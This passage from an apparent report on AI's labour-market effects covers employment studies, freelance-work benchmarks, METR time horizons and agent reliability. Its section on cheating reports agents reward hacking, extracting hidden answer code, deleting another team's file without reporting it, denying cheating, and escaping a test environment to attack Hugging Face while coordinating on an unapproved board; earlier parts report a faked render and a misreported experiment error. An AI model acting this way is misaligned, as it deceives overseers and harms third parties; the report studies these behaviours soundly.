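| Danish study | No effect on pay or hours | Average effects under about 1%, and people whom firms did not hire |

AI could displace many workers without a clear effect on the monthly job totals. Goldman's estimate implies 125,000 displaced workers a month, which is about the smallest change the employer survey can detect, and new jobs elsewhere would offset much of it. If unemployment rose by one point among the most exposed quarter of the labour force, about 430,000 more people would be unemployed and the national rate would rise by a quarter of a point. An ordinary hiring slowdown could have the same effect.

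Mass unemployment, such as ten million more people out of work, would show up in every nationwide survey in the table. It is uncertain whether AI has reduced young people's employment in exposed occupations by between a few hundred thousand and two million jobs, and whether prospects for the experienced workers above them are worsening too slowly to measure.

### What would settle whether AI is the cause

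Most of the studies compare exposed occupations with less exposed ones, which differ in many other ways. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would be more direct, but ADP removes firms' names from its data, so the economists compared states instead. Employment of the most exposed young workers fell by about 19% in the states where people use Claude most, and fell least in the states where they use it least. The states also differ in their industries, so this comparison adds only a little evidence.

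Comparisons between firms are also hard to interpret, because firms choose whether to adopt AI. A fast-growing company may buy AI tools and hire juniors at the same time, while a struggling one may buy them to cut costs. The most convincing evidence would come from a randomised trial, like the one that trained a random selection of startups in how to use AI. Researchers could persuade several hundred large employers to introduce agents in different departments in a random order, then count how many people under 26 each department hires over the next two or three years. If the departments that went first hired markedly fewer, AI would be the cause at those firms. Little or no difference would mean that most of the shortfall came from something else.

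The trial would still not show whether the young people found equally good work elsewhere. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal data for that would cover every US job, be updated frequently, and include each worker's age and occupation. No US source provides all of this today.

A recovery in hiring would be an easier test, and it may come sooner. If firms hire freely again and young people in exposed jobs catch up with the rest, the low-hire economy probably caused most of the gap. If hiring recovers everywhere except in exposed entry-level jobs, and the gap opens first in the occupations whose tasks AI has most recently become able to do, it will be very hard to attribute the gap to anything but AI.

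## Whether AI can finish whole pieces of paid work

Employment data show what employers have done with AI, which may be much less than AI would let them do. To test the technology directly, some researchers have AI agents redo work that a professional has already finished, and people judge whether a client would accept the agent's version. On the best-known test, the Remote Labor Index, the top score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026. That month, Epoch AI found that no model met the standard Epoch sets for its own employees.

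### How the Remote Labor Index works

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data, published the index in October 2025. It consists of 240 projects, most of which freelancers had done for clients. Each project includes a written brief, the files that go with it and the finished work that the professional handed over.

To find the projects, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. They dropped 21 that didn't suit a test. Some needed physical work, such as local photography. Others took too long to show results, such as improving a website's search ranking, or produced something that judges couldn't easily inspect in a web browser, such as code that runs on servers. The researchers then advertised for freelancers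 in the other 43 categories and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. The 358 freelancers they recruited had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork. The researchers collected 550 projects and cut them to 240, removing, among others, those that were incomplete or required contact with a client. The final set covers 23 categories, including 3D modelling, architecture, video, audio and data analysis.

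The average project took its freelancer 28.9 hours and cost $633, or about $22 an hour. Half took less than 11.5 hours, and half cost less than $200.

Three people judge each AI deliverable against the freelancer's. A grade of 1 means a reasonable client would not accept it, a 2 means it meets the brief as well as the freelancer's work, and a 3 means it is also better overall. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that get a 2 or a 3 from the majority. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish, so the judges grade the work as a whole.

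Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time. That figure is weaker evidence of reliable judging than it seems, because the first agents failed nearly every project, and judges who rejected everything without looking would have always agreed. Agreement matters more now that the best model's work passes about 40% of the time.

### The rise from 2.5% to 41.3%

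The last column of this table converts each score into a number of projects.

| Model | Score published | Automation rate | Projects accepted, out of 240 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | By February 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | By November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
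| Claude Opus 5.5 | By November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

Early reports, including Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*, gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1%, but that figure was provisional. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), US export controls interrupted the test when Fable 5 had attempted 218 of the 240 projects and succeeded on 35. Even if it had failed all the others, it would have scored 14.6%. Its final score implies that it succeeded on three of the last 22.

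The November scores come from *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), which took them from comparisons that Anthropic published with Fable 5.2. The top score had risen sixfold by July and more than sixteenfold by November, doubling about every three months. That pace cannot last, because one more doubling would take the score to 83% and the next would pass 100%. The rise is too large to be explained by chance, since a score of 15.8% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points if the projects were a random sample of similar work.

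Better test conditions explain part of the rise. At launch, agents had a budget of $30 per project. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that agents also had only an hour, on computers that lacked much of the software they needed. By July they had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when a project called for one, and a virtual desktop with over 30 professional programs. They could operate these programs as a person would, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The budget rose to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, because Anthropic charges more for each token (the small chunks of text that models read and write).

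The July tests also added a second agent as a critic because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The critic opens the files, compares them with the brief and sends back complaints, and the first agent revises until the critic is satisfied or the budget runs out.

Better models probably account for most of the gain. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 3.75% after the organisers had extended the time limit and installed more software, so those changes alone did little. In July, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 both had a critic and the same kind of desktop, but Fable 5 completed two and a half times as many projects. The critic's contribution is harder to judge because Scale's leaderboard has no older model that worked with one.

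The larger budgets affect whether AI is worth using. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every project, its 240 attempts would have cost $36,000 and produced 38 acceptable deliverables, or $947 per acceptable deliverable. A freelancer's project cost $633 on average. With the same budget, Fable 5.2's 99 successes would have cost $364 each. These figures are upper limits on AI spending, since the Center chose budgets that most attempts would not exhaust. They leave out the time of the client, who has to check every deliverable to find the good ones.

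### How agents fail

When the index launched, 45.6% of failed projects had poor-quality work, such as childlike drawings, and 35.7% had incomplete work, such as a video that stopped too early. In 17.6% the files were corrupt, empty or in the wrong format, and in 14.8% parts of the work did not match, as when a house changed shape between two views. Some projects failed in more than one way. The few successes were mostly sound effects, logos, advertisements, written reports and data retrieval.

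By July the failures were less obvious. One client wanted a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude and rounded. None of the three Fable 5 deliverables that the Center published would have passed as finished work.

A good-looking deliverable can be misleading. In one bathroom redesign, the client wanted a floor plan and renders, which are realistic pictures calculated from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a misshapen 3D model with no surface textures, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom and submitted that as the render. A client who looked only at the picture might have accepted it, then found that no builder could work from the model.

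Long projects were no harder for the agents than short ones, which is a problem for the common practice of rating a model by the length of task it can complete. The agents took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours, but failed at work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music.

### Why the automated judge overrated new models

Human judges are slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace them with an agent. The agent inspected both deliverables and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers adjusted how strict it was until it accepted about 3% of the work of four earlier models, close to the 3.3% that human judges had accepted. They then used it unchanged on two models it had not evaluated before.

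| Model | Human judges accepted | Automated judge accepted | Overestimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | About 3% | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The automated judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing models. It was much worse at deciding whether a particular piece of work was good enough. Even if it had passed every acceptable GPT-5.5 deliverable, nearly two-thirds of the work it passed would still have been unacceptable.

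The Center's explanation is that judging this work takes the same skills as doing it. To catch the fake bathroom render, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect the shapes. Agents that are bad at using such programs therefore do poorly at both the work and the judging. The adjustment probably failed for a related reason. Earlier models often left out files or produced obviously bad work, so a judge could reject it without looking closely. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, and the remaining ones are harder to see.

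This limits how soon firms can use AI to check AI's work. The AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment caught wrong figures in short briefs because the right ones were in company filings, but no document contains the right answer for a ring or an advertisement.

### Why scores on other tests are higher

AI scores much higher on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professionals' tasks, than on the Remote Labor Index. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro matched or beat the professional on 74% of GDPval tasks, up from GPT-5's 39%, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 4%. Brand and Burnham compared the two tests with a third, APEX-Agents, by the company Mercor.

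| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the tasks | Mostly real freelance projects | Experts wrote them | Experts wrote them to be hard for AI |
| Kind of work | Mostly multimedia | Research and writing in 44 occupations | Investment banking, consulting, corporate law |
| Number of tasks | 240 | 1,320 | 480 |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
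| Judge | Human experts | Human experts | AI, with a list of facts to check |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

The gap between the index and GDPval has more to do with the kind of work than with its length. Brand and Burnham mention both the longer projects and AI's weakness with images, sound and video, but the July finding that agents did no worse on long projects is evidence against length as the explanation. Most GDPval tasks produce text or Microsoft Office files, which language models handle well. Some GDPval tasks are also easier for AI than they were for the professional. About 5%, such as an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, are written as if from a date that has now passed, so a model with web access can look up what happened.

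APEX-Agents is the only one of the three that imitates a cluttered office computer. The agent has to pick out the relevant documents from a collection that includes duplicates and files from unrelated projects. APEX-Agents tasks take people the least time, yet the best AI score was well below the best on GDPval. The two scores are only loosely comparable, though, because the APEX-Agents developers used AI to revise tasks until they were hard for AI.

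All three tests leave out much of what an employee does. The agent gets one set of instructions, works alone and hands in one result. It cannot ask the client what they meant or show them a draft, and it doesn't have to follow a company's policies or fit its work into a strategy. Brand and Burnham conclude that even near-perfect scores would not mean AI could replace whole professions. They expect people in these jobs to spend less time producing work and more time planning it, delegating it to AI and checking the results, as programmers already do.

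Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) points out that AI caught up with the experts on GDPval soon after OpenAI released the test, while AI's effect on the economy stayed small. This is some evidence against treating a high GDPval score as a sign that job losses are near. It does not prove that AI was unable to do the jobs, because most firms cannot reorganise in a few months.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work

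The same essay describes another approach, in which Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, gave AI agents three tasks from his own work and judged whether he would use the results. He also forecast when AI would succeed.

| Task | What happened in February 2026 | Ho's chance of success by the end of 2026 | When Ho thought success would be as likely as not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rebuild a web page that lets readers run an economic model | The page worked, but many of its predictions were wrong | 10% | Late 2027 |
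| Write an article from survey results | After about 40 comments, Ho still preferred to start again | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy a finished article to two websites | The agent copied the main text to one site but made up the footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

The third task is the easiest for a person, though it is tedious and takes about two hours. Ho compares the result with Moravec's paradox, the observation that AI often does well at things people find hard and badly at things people find easy.

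Epoch then built a larger test, with 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and planning research (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models got about as much background as a new employee would, along with their own workspace and Google account. They had one attempt at each task and no human help.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for changes. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work.

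Some of the mistakes would be serious in a research group. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models, it set the token budget (the maximum amount of text each model could produce) too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It didn't recognise the mistake and reported the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do, which would have misled anyone who read only the conclusions. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but produced a chart so crowded that readers would struggle to find its point. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one.

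A model that scores 65% may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones, so it isn't necessarily 65% of the way to doing the job. A model with an independent 65% chance of meeting each of ten requirements would meet all ten only about 1% of the time. A model's average score can therefore be well above its pass rate. In Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of professional work in 55 industries, Gemini 4 Carbon averages 77.4% but passes only 45.9% of the 122 public tasks.

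Epoch's staff found that Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so they now partly automate that task and have removed it from the test. Dropping tasks that AI has mastered makes the remaining test harder, and the scores will understate progress if Epoch keeps doing it. The effect is small so far, since adding the chart task back with full marks would raise the average only to about 68%, if all tasks count equally.

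In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that both models still fell short of the employee standard, although Fable 5.2 had just doubled the best earlier score on the Remote Labor Index. These results are compatible because a model could go from meeting 65% of Epoch's requirements to meeting 90% and still fall short of the standard, while the index counts every additional project that a client would accept.

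### How much the scores say about jobs

Fable 5.2 failed on 141 of the 240 freelance projects, so most are still beyond AI. But the sixteenfold rise in the success rate is more useful for judging a forecast that runs to 2030, and it is strong evidence against the idea that AI lacks some ability that nearly all such projects need. At a 41% success rate, having AI try each project first would also save time wherever checking its work takes less than 41% as long as doing the project.

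The index covers the kind of work that is easiest to hand over. A freelance project usually has a clear brief and a definite end, because the client has already separated it from the rest of the business. The index also excludes projects that require contact with a client. In Garicano's terms, the remaining projects are weak bundles. The Decoder's headline *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* was therefore too broad even for freelancing, since the index leaves out work such as customer service and tutoring.

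The judging may also be unreliable. Brand and Burnham wanted to know more about how the organisers stop judges from grading on superficial appearance. Epoch AI's verdict on the test, given on its *Remote Labor Index* page, is "Not enough info". If judges sometimes miss faults like the fake render, the true score is lower than the published one.

However, a 100% pass rate is probably an unfair target. Freelancers chose which samples of their work to sell, presumably leaving out their worst, and a second freelancer given the same brief would not always match the first. The organisers could measure this by hiring a second professional for some of the projects and mixing their work in with the AI's. If the second freelancers' work passed 80% of the time, an AI that scored 80% would be as good as hiring somebody new.

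An AI that reached that level would threaten freelancers and agencies that sell self-contained projects, but reaching it would not show that AI could do an employee's job. No GDPval score would show that either, because the test covers only part of the job.

With three changes, a test like Epoch's could show whether AI can do whole jobs. The tasks should be a random sample of what employees did over several months, including meetings and requests that changed halfway through, so that nobody can pick tasks because they are easy or hard for AI. The models should attempt each task many times, because an employer needs good work every time. The test should then compare how often the models meet the requirements with how often the employees do, which is unlikely to be 100%. Whole jobs would be within AI's reach if it matched the employees on tasks that make up at least 90% of the sampled working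 hours, at several employers in different occupations.

Even then, people might move on to work that AI cannot do. Ho expects this to happen in his own job. If AI became better at preparing questions for Epoch's podcast, for example, he thinks the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording. The employers would therefore have to draw a new sample of tasks after handing the old ones over to AI. If AI matched the staff on the new sample too, the staff would have little other work to move to.

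Ho thought AI had an even chance of managing all three of his tasks by early 2029, more than a year before Amodei's deadline. But he expected his job to last a few years beyond that, into the 2030s.

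## Whether AI performs consistently over long tasks

Epoch gave each model one attempt at each task. One attempt can show whether an agent can do a task, but an employer who plans to leave it unattended also needs to know how often it would succeed on repeated attempts. The best agents now succeed about half the time on software tasks that have a checkable answer and take a skilled person a week. Their reliability, meaning how consistently and predictably they succeed, has improved more slowly.

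### How METR measures the length of a task

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known measure of how long a task AI can finish. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, so the measure reflects the difficulty of the work rather than the time the AI spends on it. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

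According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks under the same instructions as the AI. They have about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that a few very slow attempts distort less. Each AI then tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the length of the task. In its simplest form the curve is

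P = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the length at which P equals 0.8.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These imply a β of about 0.8. With that β, the curve predicts that GPT-5 succeeds on 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

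A 50% success rate could mean that an agent always completes half of the tasks, or that it has an even chance of completing each one. GPT-5 was in between. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third of them, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who could tell in advance which tasks GPT-5 always completes could assign it those tasks without checking the results.

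### The latest figures

| Model | Published | 50% time horizon (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | About 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

The last row comes from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which extended the test to much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the length of task the best models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave only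 a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered that forecast much too low.

The individual numbers are rough. METR warned in May that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes the measure as saturated by August. Until the November update, human times for the longest tasks were also the least certain, because METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest.

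The estimated growth rate depends partly on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a later estimate of 129 days, with a confidence interval of 104 to 158. The November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls within that interval, so it isn't clear evidence that growth has sped up.

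Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so some of the early growth overstates how much the models improved. The best models had passed 30 minutes by 2025, so this can't explain the growth since then.

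Cheating makes a bigger difference. In its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) described a task in which the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR counts such attempts as failures, which gives the 11.3 hours in the table. Counting them as successes would give a horizon of more than 270 hours.

Most of METR's tasks are software work with clear instructions and an answer that a program can check. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. On the Remote Labor Index, agents did no worse on long projects than on short ones. The November update also included tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were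 also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### What the gap between 50% and 80% implies

GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times as long as its 80% horizon. Metvert's more recent figures are 16 hours or more at 50% and 3 to 4 hours at 80%, at least a fourfold gap. METR finds that the two horizons grow at similar rates, so the ratio between them seems to stay roughly the same while the difference in hours widens.

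If horizons grow exponentially, a constant ratio between two horizons means a constant delay between them. For example, when a model family's 50% horizon is 5.5 times its 80% horizon and doubles every 3.6 months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about nine months after the 50% horizon did. This table extends the calculation to higher success rates, using the steepness of GPT-5's curve.

| Success rate the employer needs | Longest task for GPT-5 | Longest task for a model with a 40-hour horizon at 50% | Delay behind the 50% level |
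| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 40 hours | None |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 7.3 hours | 9 months |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 2.7 hours | 14 months |
| 99% | 30 seconds | 9 minutes | 29 months |

On these assumptions, AI would complete a full day's software task 99% of the time from about August 2028, well before Amodei's deadline. The gap between 50% and 99% success rates would then be a temporary barrier.

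The bottom row, a 99% horizon of nine minutes, is the least trustworthy. METR doesn't publish a horizon at that level because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. Nine minutes also falls in the range where Fithian found that task length barely affects difficulty. The whole table assumes that the curve keeps its shape, and research on reliability gives some reason to doubt that.

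### The four dimensions of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) splits reliability into four dimensions and measures them with twelve metrics. The approach comes from engineers who build aircraft and nuclear reactors, who don't judge a system by its average success rate alone.

| Dimension | Question | How the researchers tested it |
| --- | --- | --- |
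| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing each time? | Ran each task five times |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change slightly? | Reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | Asked it to rate its confidence after each task |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Had a language model look for violations |

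The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on work such as finding information on the web and handling files. They also used 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service by having the agent talk to a customer and change bookings or issue refunds. They left out the other 24 because those tasks contain errors.

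One measure of consistent outcomes is (2*p* − 1)², averaged over all tasks, where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent completes a task. An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task scores 1, as does one that fails in all five, while four successes out of five score 0.36. An agent that completes the same nine tasks out of ten every time and one that completes every task nine times out of ten are both 90% accurate, but the first scores 1 and the second 0.64.

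Over the 24 months, overall reliability rose only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. All the models still rarely produced consistent outcomes, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models coped well when tools failed, but many still did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

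The results on predictability are mixed. Newer models' average confidence is closer to their average success rate, which helps an employer estimate how many mistakes to expect. On GAIA, however, their confidence was no better a guide to which tasks they had completed and which they had failed, and for some recent models it was worse. If an agent isn't more confident about the tasks it gets right, a manager can't use its confidence to decide which work to check.

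The overall score probably understates the improvement. It gives weight to whether an agent takes the same steps in the same order and uses the same amount of computing each time, which many employers wouldn't care about. Some of the robustness scores were already near their maximum, so they had little room to rise. Two benchmarks are a small sample, and 26 tasks are very few. But the low consistency of outcomes doesn't depend on how the researchers combined the scores, and employers would care about it.

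This result fits poorly with METR's trend. As models improve on a fixed set of tasks, they should complete more of those tasks every time rather than only sometimes, so repeated runs should agree more often. Agreement rose somewhat on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this may be because GAIA's open-ended tasks offer more ways to fail. Their study first circulated in February 2026, and the later conference version, which includes newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, still found only small gains. It doesn't cover the models behind the autumn's big jump on the Remote Labor Index, so it is unclear whether those models are also more consistent.

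### Sudden surges or gradual gains

AI could catch workers by surprise if it gained abilities in surges across the economy, but they would have more warning if it improved gradually on many tasks at once. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) describes METR's results as evidence of surges, in which AI goes from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years. The MIT group announced in April that its own research had overturned this view.

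METR's curve does imply surges. With GPT-5's steepness and a doubling time of 3.6 months, AI's success rate on tasks of a given length would rise from 10% to 90% in 28 months. But if horizons in two kinds of work differ by a factor of 1,000, one surge would come three years after the other. Each occupation could have a short, unpleasant transition while the average across occupations rose smoothly. METR tests mostly software work, so the two findings may conflict less than they appear to.

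Sudden surges in AI's abilities would be worse for workers than gradual gains. A translator or programmer could see that last year's AI fails most of the time and train for a job that is about to change completely. Gradual gains give people time to adjust and lengthen the period in which workers check AI's output and keep their jobs. But if AI improves at the same pace in many occupations, people who lose work in one have fewer others to move to. Amodei gives this as his reason for expecting AI to be worse for workers than earlier machines.

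AI's performance on freelance projects currently seems to be surging. MIT FutureTech noted in April that AI was still failing at more than 95% of them, and by November the best model completed 41%. Reliability scores seem to be improving gradually. If both patterns continue, firms will soon find that AI can do a lot of work that they still don't trust it to do unsupervised.

### Cheating when nobody is watching

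An agent can also appear to succeed through reward hacking, which means using a loophole to get a good score without doing the job properly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents do this on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and scores each by the share of runs in which it cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. The last column applies each rate to a clerk's 500 invoices a month, treating every invoice as a separate run.

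| Model | Runs with cheating | Expected in 500 runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 21 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 71 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 255 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 314 |

In one run, an agent assigned to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it before finishing. Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the margins of error are wide, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers. The scenarios may contain more loopholes than routine invoices do, so the last column is an illustration rather than a forecast.

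The differences are too large to be chance, and they weaken any general claim that AI is or isn't trustworthy. Anthropic's cheating rate fell from 14.1% with Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5, so developers can evidently reduce cheating. But even the best model would cheat several times a month in a job like the clerk's, and the cases that nobody notices would do the most damage.

Agents don't reliably report what they have done. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most didn't admit it when asked. The institute used another language model to look for cheating in the records of each run. That monitor may miss some cases, so the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the cheating rates as lower bounds.

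The worst known case happened in July 2026. Faisal reports that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer.

### People are unreliable too

Employees also make mistakes, cut corners and hide what went wrong. Firms check their work, require two signatures on large payments and limit how much money one person can move. METR's human times come only from successful attempts, so the time horizon does not measure how often the professionals failed. A fair comparison would include their failure rate as well as the agent's.

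Rabanser and colleagues accept much of this. AI coding assistants spread widely despite their mistakes because programmers review the code before using it. In their view, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works unsupervised.

Most reported mistakes are small. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model rated 79% of them as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they can't be turned into a failure rate because the number of tasks agents completed without trouble is unknown.

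Redundancy, which means having several workers do the same job and comparing the results, works well when their mistakes are independent. If three agents are each right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. But it helps much less if the agents fail on the same tasks. Suppose an agent behaves like GPT-5, always completing a third of the tasks, never completing another third, and completing the rest 70% of the time:

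- one attempt succeeds on 57% of all tasks
- a majority vote of three attempts succeeds on 59%
- three attempts and a perfect checker, who picks out any good result, succeed on 66%

No number of attempts can raise the last figure above 67%, because the agent cannot do a third of the tasks. On the rest, repeated attempts can make up for its inconsistency, but getting most of the benefit requires someone who can recognise good work.

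Agents that work together can also spread cheating to one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which more than 20,000 agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty, 33% cheated in the first round, but 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat succeed. Having an AI reviewer reject the cheat offered little protection, since 34% of agents still cheated afterward. Agents that had seen a successful cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem (70%, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record).

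In networks of 256 agents in the same experiments, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, but only 2% of the others did. This suggests that a firm could reduce cheating by keeping agents that check each other's work separate, deleting rejected cheats from the shared record, and using models from different developers. These are ordinary precautions, like not letting the person who requests a payment approve it. They make the counter-case plausible, but every layer of checking costs money, and human checkers limit how many jobs the agents can replace.

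### What would show that unattended work is dependable

Current tests are too small to show whether AI performs consistently over long tasks. METR gives an agent six attempts at each task, and an agent with a true success rate of 90% has a 53% chance of succeeding all six times. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is above 90% would take 29 successes in a row, and showing that it is above 99% would take 299.

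A better test would use several dozen kinds of week-long work from real firms. Agents would do each kind at least 30 times, with reworded instructions and occasional tool failures, and without any human help. Professionals would do some of the same work, and human graders would mark all of it without knowing who had done it. Long unattended work would be dependable if the agents met three conditions:

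- they succeeded at least as often as the professionals
- they flagged most of their own failures before handing in the work
- across at least 299 runs, none caused damage that cost more than the work was worth

Meeting the third condition would show, with 95% confidence, that such damage occurs in fewer than 1% of runs. Even that rate might be too high for payments or medicine. If an agent met all three conditions on software tasks alone, that would still be strong evidence that job losses have only been delayed.

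Insurers may provide an answer sooner. If those that now exclude AI began to cover unattended agents at about the price they charge to cover employees' mistakes, they would be judging the two risks to be similar, and insurers lose money when they misjudge risks.

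## Whether AI can cope with real settings, unusual cases and lessons from experience

An agent that passes the same prepared task 299 times in a row could still fail in an office, where some files are out of date and problems come up that nobody has seen before. Employers also expect someone who has done a job for a year to do it better than someone who has just started.

### Grounding

Grounding is the link between a system's words or plans and the actual state of the workplace or physical world. Philosophers and employers ask different questions about it.

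In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the name "symbol grounding problem" to the philosophical question of whether symbols mean anything to the system that uses them. He asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition would lead to more Chinese characters, never to the things they stand for. Harnad argued that a program that only manipulates symbols is in the same position, and that the solution is to connect symbols to an ability to recognise things through the senses.

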